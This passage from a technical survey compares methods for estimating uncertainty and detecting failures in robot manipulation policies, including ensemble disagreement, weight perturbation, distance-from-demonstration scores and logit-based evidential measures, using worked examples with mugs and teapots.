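If disagreement is epistemic, new demonstrations should help most where disagreement is high. Römer and colleagues tested this by using VFD to choose which demonstrations to request. With SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, average success over the last three rounds was 66% with VFD, 56% with the distance between sampled actions, and 53% with random choice. On a real robot, 150 demonstrations chosen with VFD led to 47% success, and 150 chosen at random led to 39%. These results are better evidence that VFD tracks missing data than its accuracy at detecting failures is, because failures have many causes besides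 missing data.

### Changing the weights of one policy

Training a second large policy is expensive, so Lee and Har create copies of a single policy and change their weights slightly. Their method, called PFD, adds a random matrix to selected weight matrices in the vision-language part:

ΔW = (σ/√d) · A · Bᵀ.

A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the strength of the change. In the main simulations, A and B had 64 columns. This takes less memory than an unrestricted change, which has up to 2,048.

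The original policy and four copies with altered weights start from the same noise and produce one action chunk each. PFD takes the variance across the five chunks, averaged over future steps and action dimensions. Because the noise is the same, differences between the chunks come only from the weights. The alterations stay fixed for a whole rollout, and the robot executes only the original policy's actions.

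Lee and Har compared PFD with ACE and the plain variance of sampled chunks on the same 6,000 LIBERO-PRO rollouts. PFD had the highest average ROC-AUC, at 87%. It beat plain variance in all 12 groups, which is good evidence that changing the weights improves on sampling alone. But ACE beat PFD in six groups, including all three based on long tasks.

PFD reached 64% in the group with moved objects where both ACE and plain variance fell below chance (possibly an example of case C). Changing the weights therefore revealed some failures that sampling missed, but far from all.

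PFD requires no training, but someone has to choose σ, the strength of the random changes to the policy's weights. These changes can produce weights that no longer fit the demonstrations, so a strong change damages the policy. Lee and Har chose σ on a real robot using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts, with one altered copy of the policy. The ROC-AUC was 75% at the best setting, 0.1, and 40% at 0.3. An operator without recorded failures could not choose σ this way. With σ set to 0.1 and four altered copies, PFD then reached 86% on the test with the unseen black cup.

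Römer and colleagues also tried replacing the second policy in VFD with a copy that had random noise added to its weights. After a search over noise strengths, this version reached 68% balanced accuracy on the real robot, compared with 70% for a second trained policy with the same reduced calculation.

### Coherent moment propagation

A Laplace approximation estimates how far a policy's weights can vary while still fitting the demonstrations, rather than changing them at random. It uses a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights, which is narrow in directions where a change would quickly raise the training loss and wide where it would not. For large policies, researchers usually apply it only to the last layer.

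This uncertainty is difficult to carry through the steps that turn noise into an action. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier method, BayesDiff, underestimates this uncertainty because it treats the weights as independent of the action produced so far, as if the policy drew new weights at every step.

Suppose the uncertainty in the weights shifts the velocity by a constant amount, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per unit of flow time. If the weights stay the same for all T steps, the shifts add up and the final position has a variance of 1 square centimetre. If each step used new weights, the shifts would partly cancel and the variance would be 1/T square centimetres, or 0.1 for ten steps and 0.01 for a hundred. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the variance BayesDiff reports is at most a constant divided by T, so using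 more steps to calculate the action more accurately pushes the reported uncertainty towards zero.

Their method, called CoMP, tracks the covariance between the weights and the partly finished action. If δx is the deviation of the action and δθ that of the weights, each step applies

δx_{i+1} = A_i δx_i + B_i δθ,

where A_i describes how an existing deviation grows or shrinks and B_i how the weights add to it. The same δθ appears in every step. One version computes A_i from the network's slopes, and another estimates it by passing a set of nearby actions through the network. On three simulated tasks, both versions came within 0.2% of the variance that the researchers measured by sampling thousands of weight settings. BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of it.

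Matching the Laplace approximation is useful only if the approximation detects unfamiliar scenes. The last layer receives features that the policy needs to choose a velocity, and these may not distinguish a teapot from a mug. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues therefore give the last layer additional inputs from the policy's internal representation of the images, the instruction and the robot's state. The weights on these inputs are zero, so the robot's actions don't change, but uncertainty about the weights contributes to the score.

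They tried this on ten simulated tasks with specific, ordinary and vague instructions. Without the additional inputs, the uncertainty scores hardly changed with the wording. With them, nearly all scores rose as the instructions became vaguer and the success rate fell. It is hard to say whether this rise reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because a vague instruction allows more actions, or epistemic uncertainty, because the researchers had fitted the approximation with successful rollouts of the specific wording, which made the vague wording less familiar.

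On nine LIBERO-90 tasks, the better version of CoMP detected failures with 79% accuracy, the best result among methods that need only one trained policy. On three other simulated tasks, ensembles of two trained policies did better. CoMP stores less than about 1% as many parameters as such an ensemble. But it takes 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5 and 3.38 seconds with SmolVLA, so it is currently better suited to choosing demonstrations than to monitoring a moving robot.

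### When models share an error

All these methods can fail when the models are wrong in the same way. The two policies in Römer and colleagues' ensembles started from one pretrained model and learned from the same demonstrations. PFD and CoMP only explore weights close to those of a single policy. If the pretrained model already represents a teapot almost exactly as it represents a mug, every version may put all its probability on the same bad grasp, so that their disagreement is zero. In Johnson and colleagues' image test, an ensemble of eight networks gave the same low estimate before and after the images were scrambled, while the actual error nearly tripled.

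It is unclear how serious this is for robots. Römer and colleagues found that the number of models had little effect on the correlation between VFD and task success. They interpret this to mean that two fine-tuned policies differ enough to be useful. It could also mean that additional policies fine-tuned from the same base model repeat the same errors, although four policies did detect failures better than two on the real robot. An ensemble of separately pretrained models would be a stronger test, but very expensive.

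### Small weight changes that flip the choice

Fixing the noise does not fully prevent valid alternatives from affecting PFD. Suppose a policy grasps from the left when the noise is below 0 and from the right when it is above 0, and each change to the weights shifts this boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then, for about 8% of noise samples, at least one of four copies with altered weights chooses a different side from the original policy.

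If one of the five grasps lands on the other side of the mug, 8 centimetres away, the variance is about 10 square centimetres, compared with 0.09 for shifts of 3 millimetres within one side. Yet the distributions have barely changed. Moving the boundary by 0.1 raises the probability of a left grasp from 50% to 54%, a divergence of 0.003 nats.

VFD estimates this divergence, so such flips should affect it much less. CoMP is more vulnerable because it also follows a single noise sample and measures the variance of the finished action. Nobody seems to have measured how often flips cause false alarms. Flips could be one reason ACE, which depends less on the distance between alternatives, outperformed PFD on the long tasks.

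### Strong correlation between the two estimates

Even methods that compare distributions may not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both terms of the entropy decomposition for 12 methods on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the terms was at least 0.78 for every method, including ensembles, so images with a high estimate of one kind of uncertainty tended to have a high estimate of the other.

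Some correlation between ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. Robot demonstrations could produce a similar correlation. If half of the demonstrators go left around an obstacle and half go right, each route has half as much data as the path before the branch, so epistemic uncertainty may be higher after the branch.

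The way probabilities depend on logits could explain part of the rest. Suppose two models differ by 1 in the gap between their left and right logits. If the gaps are −0.5 and 0.5, the models give a left grasp probabilities of 38% and 62%, and the mutual information is 0.03 nats. If the gaps are 5.5 and 6.5, both models give it more than 99%, and the mutual information is 0.0003 nats. The same difference in logits produces much less mutual information when both models are confident. Per-token mutual information could therefore miss the teapot with the large handle, for which the gap was 6, for much the same reason that entropy misses it.

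These results come from image classifiers, and the correlation could be weaker in robot policies. Disagreement can still be useful when the correlation is high, as the foreign sentences in the translation test show. But the high correlation means that a score derived from the epistemic term may still respond to valid alternatives. Mucsányi and colleagues obtained a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing the entropy of an ordinary network with a separate score for an image's distance from the training images.

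### The four cases

The table applies when the monitor compares two models. For case D, both models must also spread their probability over several grasps of the teapot.

| Case | Distance between sampled actions | Divergence between distributions | Where the divergence goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar, one way | Low | Low | Seldom |
| B: familiar, several ways | High | Low | High if each model has learned only one of the ways |
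| C: unfamiliar, confident | High if the models choose different grasps | High if the models choose different grasps | Low if the models share an error |
| D: unfamiliar, spread out | High | High if the models spread their probability differently | Low if both learned the same spread |

Comparing distributions removes the usual false alarm in case B and can flag case C, which no score based on one policy's spread can detect. Comparing sampled actions can also reveal a disagreement in case C, but the distance between samples is high in case B too. In case D, two models that both split evenly between the sides of the teapot have zero divergence, so the monitor treats the teapot like an ordinary mug that people have grasped from both sides.

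## Distance from the training demonstrations

A monitor can ignore the policy's actions and measure how far the current observation is from those in the demonstrations. It then doesn't depend on agreement between policies, which can agree about a teapot even if neither was trained on one. Ideally, the teapot would get a high score even when the policy is confident, and a mug in the open would get a low score regardless of how many sides people grasped it from.

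Most methods compare the policy's embeddings rather than the camera images themselves. Comparing images pixel by pixel would work badly, since a shadow can change more pixels than a new object does.

### The kernel-variance head

Keller and colleagues attach a small extra calculation, which they call a head, to a policy that has already finished training. They run the policy on observations from its own demonstrations and store the resulting embeddings, z₁ to z_N. The similarity of two embeddings is

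k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ determines how fast it falls. A new embedding z gets the score

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z).

Here k(z, Z) lists the similarities between z and all stored embeddings, K contains the similarities of the stored embeddings to one another, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With a single stored embedding, the formula reduces to

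u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ).

Suppose the embedding is a single number x, which measures how far a mug's handle sticks out to the left, and the only demonstration has x = 1. The table uses ℓ = 0.5 and λ = 0.001.

| New object | x | Similarity to the mug | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same mug | 1.0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| A very similar mug | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| A mug with a longer handle | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
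| A teapot with a large handle | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

The policy's entropy for this teapot is only 0.02 nats, but the distance score is at its maximum. If someone records a demonstration with the teapot and adds its embedding, the score at x = 3 drops to 0.001, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should.

The formula comes from Gaussian process regression, a method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements. The score is the variance that remains at z after measurements at all the stored points, and it depends on where the measurements are but not on their values. Keller and colleagues did not supply the demonstrators' actions as the measured values, but doing so would not have changed the score. For the same starting image, ten demonstrations that all reach left give the same score as ten that divide evenly between left and right.

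Valid alternative actions can still have small indirect effects on the score. Once the hand has moved to one side, only half of the demonstrations contain a similar image, but this barely changes the score. At a point with n identical stored embeddings, the score is λ/(n + λ), so having five instead of ten raises it only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The policy also learned its embeddings by predicting actions, so the variety in those actions may influence which scenes have similar embeddings.

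The score drops close to its minimum after one demonstration, but one demonstration may not be enough to teach the policy the task.

### Two heads compared with ensembles

Keller and colleagues tested two heads, KV-CTX and KV-DEC, on SmolVLA. KV-CTX uses the robot's state and the embeddings of the camera images and the instruction. KV-DEC uses a layer in the part of the network that generates actions, near the end of the process that turns noise into a movement. This process starts from the same noise for every observation, so random choices between grasps do not add variation.

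The researchers compared the heads with velocity-field disagreement (VFD) and generative uncertainty (GU), two scores that require a second trained policy. The first test checked whether a score's average was high on tasks where the policy often failed. In the second, they handed the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy and measured the gain in success on a scale from 0 for random referral to 1 for a perfect choice in hindsight. In the third, they used each score to choose 75 demonstrations for further training.

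| Score | Policies needed | Correlation with task failure | Referral gain | Success after added training (%) | GPU-minutes to score 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 65.7 | 0.8 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 61.8 | 8.9 |
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 61.9 | 38.8 |
| GU | 2 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 64.4 | 13.8 |

Choosing demonstrations at random led to 54.7% success. The four scores are too close to rank from three training runs. Over 15 rounds of added demonstrations, KV-CTX needed about 15 GPU-minutes of extra computation, while VFD needed about 15 GPU-hours, mostly to train the second policy.

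The heads never requested the same demonstration twice, because an observation gets a very low score as soon as it is stored. On average, 69 of the 75 requests produced a new demonstration with VFD, and 63 did with GU. Part of the heads' success may come from avoiding repeats, which a simple rule could also prevent.

### What a count of demonstrations can explain

The number of demonstrations for each task tracked success better than any of the scores, and it did at least as well as they did in referral, with a gain of 0.52. Keller and colleagues conclude that the usual LIBERO-10 evaluation mainly measures how well a score separates tasks the demonstrations cover from tasks they don't.

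At the start, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at the three tasks with demonstrations and almost never at the other seven. Any score that separated these two groups of tasks would look well calibrated, even if it did not distinguish difficult starting positions from easy ones within a task.

The researchers ran the policy three times from each starting position to measure how much of the variation in outcomes within a task was predictable. Before any demonstrations were added, differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance in outcomes, and repeatable differences between starting positions for only 3% to 7%. After ten rounds, starting positions accounted for 20% to 25%, but 44% came from differences between reruns from the same position, which a score computed before the robot moves cannot predict.

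Across all 500 starting situations, KV-CTX and VFD had a rank correlation of 0.81, but within tasks the correlation was only about 0.26. The two scores single out different positions, and the outcomes are too noisy to show which score's choices are better.

### Changing one input at a time

Keller and colleagues then made controlled changes to the starting scenes. For these tests they trained new policies on all ten tasks and stored every tenth frame of the demonstrations, about 10,000 observations. The table gives the ROC-AUC, in per cent, for distinguishing changed scenes from unchanged ones.

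| Change | KV-CTX | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| One typo in a word that names no object | 86 | 97 | 82 |
| Light at 40% of normal | 80 | 84 | 77 |
| Camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 84 | 89 | 79 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 76 | 82 | 69 |
| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| Another task's instruction, naming absent objects | 93 | 100 | 97 |
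| Average of all 17 changes | 81 | 86 | 80 |

Separate heads for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's state showed which input had changed. The robot-state head detected the wrong hand position perfectly, although KV-CTX missed it. None of the separate heads detected the instruction from another task, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. KV-CTX and KV-DEC detected it because they use embeddings that already combine the network's inputs.

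With such changes, distance also predicted failure within a task. KV-DEC had a ROC-AUC of 79% for failure, compared with 75% for VFD. Under standard LIBERO conditions, KV-DEC's ROC-AUC was 61%. Distance is evidently more useful when failures come from visible changes than from chance during the attempt.

### Random network distillation and logpZO

The 2025 detector by Römer and colleagues measures novelty by random network distillation (RND). A first network with random, fixed weights turns the policy's embedding of each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful rollouts. Its error should be small for a familiar mug and larger for a teapot, because it was never trained to match the first network's output for teapots. The method worked much better with the policy's embeddings than with raw images,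 which contain visual detail irrelevant to the task.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* introduced another novelty score, logpZO. The method trains a flow-matching model to turn familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the model's output for a new observation. For 64-dimensional Gaussian noise, the squared length has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of about 11, so a score of 120 would clearly indicate an unfamiliar observation.

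*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* compared logpZO with eight other scores in simulation and with most of them on real robots that folded towels or wiped up a spill. LogpZO had the best accuracy in about half of the comparisons. In simulation it took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, which samples 256 action chunks, took 1.45 seconds. The researchers noticed that learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

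Römer and colleagues tested both novelty scores in the same five environments where they tested action-chunk entropy (ACE). The table also includes PCA-kmeans, which measures the distance from an embedding to the nearest cluster of familiar embeddings. All figures are averages in per cent.

| Score | Failures detected | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 89 | 55 |
| logpZO | 55 | 16 |
| PCA-kmeans | 99 | 76 |
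| ACE | 92 | 44 |

RND flagged 55% of successful rollouts, although its conformal threshold was set to allow at most 10% false alarms. The researchers had changed the conditions in most of the test rollouts, so the 10% limit was not guaranteed for those rollouts. They had also used the same successful rollouts to train RND and to set its threshold. A network's error is usually lower on its own training data, which would make the threshold too low.

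*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* tested these scores on surgical tasks. With images from a camera on the instrument, logpZO detected 62% of failures and RND 42%, and each flagged 2 of 80 successes. ACE detected 29% with no false alarms. logpZO detected all 40 cases of simulated blood on the lens, but when the camera froze, it detected only one failure in ten and RND detected none. A frozen camera keeps sending a familiar image, so no single frame looks new.

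*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure of novelty. It records the mean and covariance of the policy's last-layer features over the training data, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of each new observation's features from that mean. This is quick to compute but can mislead where demonstrations branch. Suppose a feature records the hand's sideways position and, after the demonstrations branch, half of the training data lie at −4 centimetres and half at +4. The mean is 0 and the variance is 16, so every demonstrated position has a squared distance of 1. A hand heading straight for the middle of the mug has a distance of 0 and is therefore rated more familiar than any demonstration.

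The kernel-variance score avoids this error because it compares the hand's position with individual observations. With a bandwidth of 1 centimetre, the score is almost 1 in the middle and close to 0 on either side. It is unclear how often the error occurs in practice, because real features have hundreds of dimensions, and other dimensions may show that the hand is in the wrong place.

### Unfamiliar scenes in which the robot succeeds

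The main objection to using any of these scores as a failure alarm is that a policy can succeed in scenes it was not trained on. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA on simulated tasks after changing the camera, lighting, instruction, layout or other conditions, and it succeeded in 751 of 1,400 attempts. An alarm that correctly flagged every changed scene would therefore have wrongly predicted failure in 54% of attempts.

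The size of a change only roughly predicts how much it reduces the policy's success rate. Among the changes that Keller and colleagues made, those that the scores detected more easily tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But of the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others led to complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

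The same problem appeared in the towel experiments, where some rollouts succeeded even though the researchers had crumpled the towel at the start or replaced it with one of a new colour. With thresholds calibrated only on familiar scenes, some scores flagged nearly all of these successes. Recalibrating on successful rollouts from the new conditions helped, but an operator would have to collect those rollouts first. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* suggests that some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky enough to justify an alarm.

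An alarm during a successful attempt in an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily an error for someone choosing what to demonstrate next, because the training data lacks that scene whether or not the robot succeeds. If every alarm stops the robot, though, the alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded.

### Requiring both novelty and action entropy

To reduce such alarms, Römer and colleagues' full system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when RND and ACE both exceed their thresholds at the same step. They reason that a robot can often handle a new scene if its actions remain well defined, and that spread-out actions in a familiar scene may come from varied demonstrations.

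They tested the rule against an alarm that needed only one high score to go off. Each cell gives the percentage of failures detected, followed by the percentage of successes left unflagged.

| Threshold | Both scores high | Either score high |
|---|---|---|
| Time-varying, without a guarantee | 91 / 65 | 100 / 5 |
| Time-varying conformal band | 72 / 84 | 98 / 18 |
| Constant conformal threshold | 59 / 87 | 93 / 43 |

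An alarm that needed only one high score was almost useless with the first threshold, because it flagged 95% of successful rollouts and typically went off in failed ones after about 2% of the maximum time. The same alarm was more reasonable with a constant threshold, and an operator for whom missing a failure is very serious might prefer it.

The false-alarm guarantee also depends on how the two scores are combined. An alarm that requires both scores to be high cannot go off more often than an alarm on either score alone, so if each score has a conformal false-alarm limit of 5%, the combined alarm keeps that limit. If one high score is enough to trigger the alarm, the combined limit is 10%.

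The novelty check's benefit for valid alternatives is less clear. Compared with ACE alone, it left only 1 to 3 percentage points more successes unflagged when the robot sorted blocks, stacked them or pushed a T-shaped block, all tasks with several ways to act. The gain was 6 points for folding a pretzel and 33 for pushing a chair, each tested on only 20 rollouts. Most of the average improvement therefore came from the chair task. RND alone flagged 58% to 74% of successes in the first three tasks, so the novelty condition probably held most of the time and blocked few alarms. In two of those three tasks, three-quarters of the test rollouts also had changed conditions, so the test contained relatively few examples of case B.

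The table applies the four cases to ideal versions of the two scores.

| Case | Novelty | ACE | Alarm if both are high | Alarm if either is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar, one way | Low | Low | No | No |
| B: familiar, several ways | Low | Slightly raised | No | Only if ACE passes its threshold |
| C: unfamiliar, confident | High | Low | No | Yes |
| D: unfamiliar, evenly split | High | Slightly raised | Only if ACE passes its threshold | Yes |
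| D: unfamiliar, scattered | High | High | Yes | Yes |

Requiring both scores to be high prevents an alarm in case B, the mug in the open, because the novelty score stays low. This holds whichever measure of action spread the monitor uses, even raw token entropy. The drawback is case C, where the policy's confidence prevents an alarm. This is harmless if the confident grasp works, and Römer and colleagues' 91% detection rate suggests that most failures in their tests came with high entropy. But that rate depends on a sensitive threshold, and with the constant threshold the combination missed 41% of failures.

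By contrast, Seligmann and colleagues' system raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance is high or consecutive action chunks keep contradicting each other. They average the contradictions over time because a successful robot may also change its plan once. This rule can detect a confident policy in an unfamiliar scene.

One of their six real-robot tasks, which involved cups, had multimodal demonstrations. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every failure above every success. With the policy X-VLA, the distance score reached 0.78, the contradiction score 0.97 and the combination 0.93. With π0.5, they reached 0.58, 0.60 and 0.63. Ignoring actions gave the distance score no advantage on this task, perhaps because failures there showed up as erratic movement.

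### Feature collapse

Any score based on embeddings can fail if the network gives an unfamiliar scene almost the same embedding as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. In the example with handles, a teapot with x = 1 gets a score of 0.001, the same as the mug, because x describes only the handle.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a network that learns to separate two groups of points in a plane. Only one direction matters for telling the groups apart, and the network squeezes the plane into a line. A point that was far from both groups lands on top of one of them. A Gaussian process that uses these features is then confident about a point unlike anything in the training data.

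They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and tested whether the Gaussian process could recognise pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. With an unconstrained network, one method had a ROC-AUC of 50%, no better than chance, although it classified 94% of the familiar photographs correctly. The ROC-AUC was 96% with a constrained network, but the two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

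The constraint keeps distances between features roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where f is the network up to its features and a and b are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing onto each other. The upper limit prevents tiny changes from producing large jumps. van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

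An engineer would have to build these constraints in during training. Keller and colleagues leave the policy unchanged so that their heads work with any existing one, and they list feature collapse among the limitations. Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain collapse partly by the objective used to train a network together with a Gaussian process, which rewards collapse. That part of the explanation doesn't apply to Keller and colleagues' heads, but ordinary policy training still provides no particular incentive to preserve differences that don't help predict the demonstrated actions.

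Feature collapse matters most in case C. A policy can be confident about a teapot because one feature is far outside the range of the mugs, which a distance score will detect. It can also be confident because the teapot's features match those of a mug beside the wall. The policy then outputs the same actions for both, and no score that uses only those features can distinguish them.

Good results in simulation may hide such cases, because simulated failures can look very unusual. *SAFE* found that failed π0-FAST rollouts clustered in one region of the embedding space, largely because the arm moved into strange positions and out of the camera's view. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the embeddings of failed and successful rollouts were not easy to separate.

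Keller and colleagues also rotated the target object by 90 degrees, which can call for a different grasp. The ROC-AUC for detecting this change was only 63% with KV-CTX and 66% with KV-DEC. A separate head on the wrist camera's embedding, before the network combines its inputs, reached 71%. Some of the information may therefore be lost later in the network, and some may be lost when the heads average each image into a single vector.

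## Evidence read from token logits and detectors trained on outcomes

An autoregressive policy computes a logit for every token before converting the logits to probabilities, and different sets of logits can give the same probabilities. Some researchers treat the size of the logits as a sign of how much training data supports a prediction. Others train a small network on labelled rollouts to recognise what usually comes before a failure.

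### Logits as counts

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the logit method for language models in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. When they asked about the future of the universe, the model assigned a high probability to the only hypothesis it had learned. These probabilities made the model look less reliable on the easy question than on the unsolved one.

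They argue that probabilities discard the amount of evidence. A model that saw a question three times, with three different answers, can end up with the same probabilities as one that saw it 3,000 times with the same three answers. Their method therefore treats the logits as counts in a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. The distribution narrows as the counts grow.

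Karli and colleagues apply this to the action tokens of π0-FAST. With α₁ to α_K for the K largest logits and α₀ for their sum, they compute

AU = −Σ (α_k/α₀) · [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)],

EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. AU is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty and EU epistemic uncertainty. The table compares two pairs of top logits, with K = 2.

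| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the first pattern as "I know more than one answer", which would fit the mug in the open (case B), and the second as "I do not know", which would fit the teapot for which the policy favours neither side (case D). A low AU with a high EU would mark a confident guess about something unfamiliar (case C). If this interpretation is right, AU and EU from a single policy can distinguish all four cases without extra training.

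On a question-answering benchmark, the product of AU and EU separated correct from incorrect answers with a ROC-AUC of 70% to 80% across six LLaMA language models, compared with 64% to 73% for entropy. Another experiment used tweets that can express several emotions. The model named one emotion and could add a second, gaining a point if the second was right and losing one if it was wrong. All six models did better using EU to decide when to add a second emotion than using entropy, by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

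*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, which resembles case C. A score based on the logits predicted errors with a ROC-AUC of 59% to 67%. The paper compared the score only with entropy over meanings, which is always zero for such questions and so has a ROC-AUC of 50%. Ordinary token probabilities might have predicted errors as well as the logits did.

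### What training leaves open

For a correct token y, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits z is

−ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ exp(z_k).

Adding a constant c to every logit changes the first term by −c and the second by +c, so the loss stays the same. Adding 8 to the logits (2, 2) gives (10, 10), which lowers EU from 0.33 to 0.09 although the policy has learned nothing new.

This can even reverse the ranking of a mug and a teapot. In the earlier handle example, the left logit exceeded the right one by 2 for a mug and by 6 for a teapot with a large handle. A network can produce these gaps in several ways.

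| How the gap widens | Mug logits | Teapot logits | Mug EU | Teapot EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left logit rises | (12, 10) | (16, 10) | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Left rises and right falls | (11, 9) | (13, 7) | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Right logit falls | (10, 8) | (10, 4) | 0.100 | 0.125 |

All three networks give the same probabilities and have the same training loss, but the first network's EU is lower for the teapot than for the mug, and the third's is higher.

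Ma and colleagues anticipate this objection in their paper on logits, where they rewrite the cross-entropy as a loss used for evidence-based training plus a remainder. They argue that this form penalises shifts in the logits, but splitting a loss into two parts doesn't change its total or its gradient. In their example, the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first token is correct, moving from the first pair to the second raises the evidence part from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the remainder from −0.517 to −0.533, so the total stays at 0.127.

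*Semantic Energy*, which has the same first author, concedes that cross-entropy does not pin down the logits' scale. It attributes the logits' usefulness to the way training starts and to regularisation. But if these held the average of all logits at zero in every scene, the probabilities would determine every logit. EU would then be a function of the probabilities and could not distinguish a mug from a teapot with the same action distribution. If the average varies between scenes, it may carry extra information, but the loss does not determine whether teapots get a higher or lower average.

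*CalArena* (2026) tested whether raw logits help calibrate image classifiers. On ImageNet, one calibration method did much worse with raw logits than with log-probabilities, and never improved on the uncorrected classifier. The test concerned calibration, so raw logits might still help detect unfamiliar images.

Logits can also be negative, unlike counts. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a recent application to language models, replaces negative logits with zero. This doesn't determine the amount of evidence either. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) proves that the loss can approach zero while the total evidence either stays bounded or grows without limit. For example, the logits (0, −10) and (10, 0) give the same near-certain prediction, but after the replacement, EU is 1 (its maximum) for the first pair and 0.17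 for the second.

EU also depends on how many tokens are valid. Suppose K is 10, every valid token has a logit of 10 and every other token has a logit of 2. EU is 0.26 with one valid token, 0.22 with two and 0.14 with five. The lower EU would help prevent false alarms at branches, but a mug beside the wall, with fewer valid grasps, would look less familiar than a mug in the open even if people had demonstrated both equally often.

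### Networks trained to output evidence

The logit method borrows from evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output Dirichlet counts directly, usually with a penalty that limits the evidence. Ordinary cross-entropy training has no such penalty, so criticism of evidential networks applies more strongly to logits taken from an already trained policy.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what many of these networks learn. With the usual starting count of 1 for each option, the ideal counts for a scene x are

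α(x) = 1 + η(x)/λ,

where η(x) lists the true probabilities and λ is the weight of the penalty. For the mug in the open, a λ of 0.1 gives counts of (6, 6), and a λ of 0.01 gives (51, 51). The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on increasingly large sets of images, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate hardly changed.

They see these networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs that learn to give familiar images a large total count, which would explain why the networks do well in detection tests. A smaller λ improved detection, although in the formula it only raises the target count.

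Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, trained ordinary networks on 100 training sets drawn from a simulated problem, one network per set, and measured directly how much the predictions varied. The evidential networks' estimates differed substantially from this spread, especially where there were no training data. They also prove that a loss that depends only on the average prediction is the same for counts such as (2, 2) and (10, 10). A penalty determines which counts are learned by setting what they call an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. They conclude that the estimates can be used to compare inputs but have no meaning as absolute amounts.

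A robot alarm needs only a correct ranking, because calibration can set the threshold on any scale. But it is unclear whether logits from an ordinary policy rank the mug and the teapot correctly.

Defenders of evidential networks have accepted much of this criticism. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, agree that the estimated uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They interpret it as "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the class probabilities given one trained network. When they corrupted images more heavily, this estimate rose along with two other measures of that spread, while disagreement in an ensemble followed a different trend. Their version detected unfamiliar images about as well as earlier evidential networks or better, but it does not measure the uncertainty captured by an ensemble.

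*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tests another variant on growing subsets of an image collection and reports qualitative evidence that the variant's epistemic uncertainty score changes with the amount of data. The paper defends using the score for relative comparisons and acknowledges that the variant shares the general limitations of evidential methods.

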